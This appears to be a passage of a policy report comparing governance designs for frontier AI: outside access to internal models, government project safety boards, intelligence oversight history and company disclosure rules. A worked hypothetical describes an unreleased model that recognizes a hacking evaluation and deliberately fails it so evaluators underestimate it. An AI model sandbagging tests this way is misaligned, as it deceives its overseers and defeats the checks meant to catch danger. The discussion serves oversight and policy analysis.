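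Pre-release testing, whether secret or published, would also have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. That model was unreleased, so it would never have reached the 30-day window in which the American government asks to see new systems.

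## Proposals to keep some parts secret and open others to scrutiny

Several proposals would keep model weights, and sometimes training methods, secret but open developers' internal models and safety evidence to scrutiny, to catch flaws in models that never reach the public. They differ mainly in who would get access and whether those people could do more than object.

### Letting outsiders examine internal models

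Kokotajlo recommends, for the AI Futures Project, that company leaders publicly promise never to train AGI in secret, even if they could. Reporting rules, either voluntary or required by law, would then make it hard to break the promise unnoticed. Once a model reached a set score on certain tests, its developer would start publishing its best internal results on every capability of interest. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments, and its employees could criticize it online without approval.

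This proposal would hide the weights and training methods but very little of the safety evidence. Academics, employees and the public would do the checking, but none of them could stop the work, so a company could comply fully and ignore every objection. A company could also delay reporting by not running the tests that trigger it.

Kokotajlo had earlier agreed on a milder version with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024), they proposed that a company announce when it first observes a major new capability, without explaining how it achieved it. The company would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, along with a safety case. It could redact the safety case,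 and no regulator would have to approve it. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers, based on the vetoed bill.

Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal testing center could announce a capability without naming the company. That would help competitors less, but it would also make it hard for the public to pressure the company. Publishing a model's intended goals helps users tell a fault from a deliberate choice. But it wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty, because a company could publish one set of goals and train the model on another.

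Outside access can also be much less useful than it sounds. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR evaluator, describes a review of risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. When more people could, they raised many considerations that were new to the group. In a separate exercise inside a company, one METR employee hid from his manager for three weeks how the work was going.

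Reviewers with security clearances would face the same problem under need-to-know rules, since a group of a hundred experts who can't discuss their findings with each other may discover less than a group of ten who can.

Kokotajlo's group has since proposed opening up almost everything. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, under which each country would monitor the other's data centers. The plan compares three ways to continue research under such an agreement. The table's last column shows how far ahead of a covert rival a developer would be after a year if they started level and the rival learned only what leaked. It applies the group's guesses about leaks to the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

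| Design | What people outside can see | Share of new methods that leak | Advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training records, but not the weights | 67% | 1.4 times |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly redacted | 47% | 1.8 times |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | 14% | 2.6 times |

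The group calls its guesses very rough and says it has no expertise in security. If the guesses are about right, opening the research to everyone gives away less than it seems to, because researchers who go home from a filtered project would leak nearly half of its methods anyway. To keep the leaked share down to 14%, the researchers and auditors would have to stay inside the site without communicating with anyone outside, so the public would have to trust auditors it couldn't talk to.

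Under total transparency, the weights would stay in the data center, and even the researchers couldn't view them directly. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second and copied to a public database. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days at that rate, so the limit would give people time to notice a theft but wouldn't prevent one.

The group recommends total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. It also thinks transparency would give companies less reason to take certain risks. For example, a company might develop models that reason in a form people can't read if this made them more capable. But if every competitor could copy the method immediately, the company would give up a useful safety check without gaining a lasting advantage.

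But total transparency might also discourage companies from looking for problems. The group worries that companies would avoid tests that might embarrass them, since they couldn't keep the results private. The METR evaluator likes the plan but points out that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. The evaluator expects the world will probably have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

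### Checks inside a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a government-run project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. It announces four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what happens afterward.

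She then proposes seven features:

- Required reports on dangerous capabilities, with protected channels for dissent.
- Rules for pausing work.
- A board with binding authority.
- An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- An office that tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises, including a coup by people in the project.
- A research program on verifying international agreements.
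- Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for pauses would let any technical worker, however junior, halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. The worker would tell one designated person, who would have no contact with the model while on duty so that it couldn't manipulate them. The worker would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power, but only briefly without senior support.

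The board would consist mostly of civilian technical experts. Before the project trained a much larger model or started using a new one internally, its staff would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding.

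Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing the board's members much as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, are chosen. The president nominates up to five experts, no more than three from one party, and the Senate must confirm them. The Department of Energy has to give that board access and answer its recommendations, but the department can reject them. Her board would have a veto, much like the offices that can block a submarine's certification under SUBSAFE.

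Suitable board members might be hard to find, because the project would probably have hired many of the people who know the most about frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking at independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She also admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more capable than today's. If the board followed its own rules, it would therefore have to stop the project, perhaps for a long time, and a president who feared losing to China might replace the board rather than accept the delay.

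The design would also do less to prevent abuse of power than to prevent accidents. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, not what its operators used it for, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most of the problem of concentrated power for others to solve.

### How well overseers of secret agencies have done

A classified AI project would presumably answer to inspectors general and congressional committees, as American intelligence agencies do. The agencies' history suggests that these overseers can correct abuses but often learn about them late and can't easily get independent advice.

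After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some communications without a court's permission. The White House told only a few members of Congress, and the public didn't learn about the program until the *New York Times* reported it in 2005. One of those members, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A senator who received a safety case for an advanced AI model under the same rules would be even less able to evaluate it.

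A secret court oversaw the NSA program that collected records of Americans' phone calls. The court had binding authority and had set rules for searching the records. In January 2009 it learned that the NSA had been breaking those rules since 2006, and only because the government reported the violations. For several months afterward, the NSA needed the court's approval for individual searches. An AI safety board could also learn of problems late, because it too would depend on the project to report them.

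Legislators who do know the facts may be unable to use them. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't reveal why. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk. A board of outsiders with security clearances then reviewed the phone program and reported that it had found no case where the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board did good work and published it, but only after the leak had made clear what to investigate.

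Inspectors general work inside the government but have some independence from the officials they investigate. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used methods the Justice Department hadn't approved. The public couldn't read most of the report until 2009. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress, so the inspector general told congressional committees that it existed, and they obtained it within weeks. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020 and dismissed about 17 others at once in January 2025.

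As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, inspectors general can examine an agency's records, issue subpoenas and receive whistleblowers' complaints. The Pentagon's reports to Congress must become public within 60 days, except for material that would harm national security. But inspectors general are unlikely to have staff who can test an alignment method. She suggests appointing a special inspector general with technical staff, as Congress did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

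She also recommends a procedure used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the result. In her version, a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. The procedure is better than a hotline because it requires someone to resolve the disagreement.

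The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That wording fits a known defect, such as a cracked pipe, better than a suspicion that a model might be hiding its goals. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. This change would help honest employees, but agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters even when rules prohibited retaliation.

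Overseers have done better when they could inspect the work themselves. The members of Congress who found poorly guarded nuclear weapons in Europe in 1960 had visited the bases, and the physicists who confirmed Peurifoy's warnings in 1990 understood how the weapons worked.

### Keeping development in companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government could block dangerous products, halt development until the company met safety and security standards, and vet staff to prevent espionage. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company or force out foreign investors. Bostrom thinks the current situation is fairly close to this.

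He compares this with a project like the Manhattan Project. In his model, the company and the government could each block the other, and the work would remain in civil society, which is more transparent than the security services. Foreign countries would also have less reason to race if they could own part of the winner, though he doesn't expect this to stop China's own efforts.

Bostrom doesn't say exactly what the company should disclose, and some of his suggestions would weaken outside scrutiny. He says AI companies stay private partly because selling shares on an American exchange requires public reports, and he suggests a company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize disclosure. He would also place data centers in several countries, where security allows, so that no government could easily seize them all, though that would make the weights harder to guard.

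The need for speed creates a further problem for Bostrom's model. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects ordinary regulation to be too slow, so the government might need to place its own people inside the company or meet regularly with its leaders. Officials could then act quickly, but working together every day would make the company and the White House less independent of each other, and they could agree to keep the same secrets.

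The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations, also wants to keep development in companies but is much more specific about information. It lists five categories that would help outsiders understand automated AI research:

1. General AI capabilities and the science behind them.
2. The ability of AI systems to do AI research.
3. How far each company has automated its own research.
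4. How each company manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred.
5. The goals and principles each company gives its models.

The Institute would leave the first three to voluntary disclosure, partly because companies used to publish such information. OpenAI, for example, described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the public needs to understand how AI systems drive research inside laboratories. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose the flattering figures, and outsiders cannot compare them with the rest.

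The Institute wants legislation for the last two categories. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to explain publicly how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk reports, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up AI research.

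The Institute would also give the federal testing center at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, and place some of its staff inside the companies, where they could learn about a dangerous model long before its release. But since the center has stopped publishing its research, these staff might inform only the White House. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the center to publish its main findings and report directly to both parties' committee leaders.

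### One deceptive model under three arrangements

Suppose a researcher tests an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognized the test and failed on purpose so that its evaluators would underestimate it. It does the same in several reruns. The model is already helping to train its successor.

The table compares a classified project with no special safety features, a company under current law, and a mixed design that combines parts of the proposals above. The mixed design keeps the weights and methods secret but includes a board with binding authority, permanent outside reviewers, a 72-hour reporting rule that covers test results, and a duty to publish a summary.

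| | Classified project | Company under current law | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns in the first days | The test team and its superiors | The test team and company leaders | Also the board, outside reviewers and the federal testing center |
| What Congress learns | Whatever officials tell a few members | Probably nothing | The committees get the evidence |
| What the public learns | Probably nothing for decades | Whatever the company or an employee reveals | A summary within weeks |
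| Who can stop the work | The project's director, senior officials and the president | The company's leaders | Any technical worker briefly, then the board, and the president |

In the classified project, the researcher's report would carry the same classification markings as the test. Staff training the successor might never see it if they worked in another compartment. The director could stop everything immediately without worrying about investors. But if he decided that the model had misunderstood the task, the researcher could only go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Neither could order a halt, and Congress would need months to cut off funding.

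Whether the company had to report the result would depend largely on why the researcher ran the test. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's reporting duty excludes deception in tests meant to provoke it. This test measured hacking, so the company might have to report the result if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the researcher had designed the test to catch the model cheating, the company wouldn't have to report the result as an incident. The exemption means that the most careful searches for deception produce the fewest reports, though it makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior all the time.

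The finding might still appear in the summary of internal risks that the company sends to the state, which the California Legislature expects about every three months. Even if the company reported an incident, legislators would see only anonymized and combined information in a yearly report (Mayer Brown, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, but the penalty would be for breaking the disclosure law, not for continuing to use the model. The researcher would have some protection as a whistleblower, but this covers employees responsible for assessing or managing risk (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*), so an engineer who only heard about the test might not qualify.

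Anthropic has proposed minimum rules under which companies would publish a safety framework and a report on each model when they deploy it. The rules wouldn't require a report on a model that never left the company. Officials might be able to force a halt, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, but only if someone told them about the model.

In the mixed design, the researcher could stop the model's work the same day. Outside reviewers could rerun the test with different instructions to check whether the model was hiding its abilities, and the board would have to vote before work resumed. The public summary could describe the behavior and the pause but leave out the test questions. China would then know that the project had stopped, and might use the time to catch up. Hastings-Woodhouse would accept this risk if the danger was serious and lasting. She would want the United States to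 tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence China could verify, and to seek a treaty.

The mixed design could still fail if the board misread the evidence or the president overruled it. Under all three arrangements, people learn about the deception only because the model wrote down what it was doing. If it had deliberately failed the test without writing that down, everyone would have thought it was bad at hacking.

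### What mixed designs cost

Reviews take time. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board's approval before the first and second stages of training, before internal use, and whenever the model gets new permissions. If each decision took two weeks, four of them would add eight weeks. The length of tasks that AI models can do is currently doubling every four months, so a rival that skipped the reviews could increase it by about 40% in those eight weeks. She also warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so she would cap the speedup. Reviewers could save some time by working inside the project continuously instead of starting from nothing at each decision.

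Security rules would also exclude many of the people who could do the work. Clearances normally go only to American citizens. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a project that required clearances for everyone would lose many of the others, perhaps to foreign competitors. A mixed design can limit the loss by requiring clearances only for people who handle model weights or sensitive methods. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, would put research on treaty verification outside the secure project because it is less sensitive and foreign experts could contribute.

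Openness would inevitably give rivals some information. If one in a thousand of Kokotajlo's 10,000 outside researchers worked for a foreign government, ten spies would have access to the internal models. They couldn't copy the weights through a monitored interface, but they could train a rival's model on the internal models' answers. The project could limit the number of questions each researcher asked and watch for groups that divided questions among themselves. Those limits would also slow honest researchers, who need to ask a model thousands of questions to find a rare failure.
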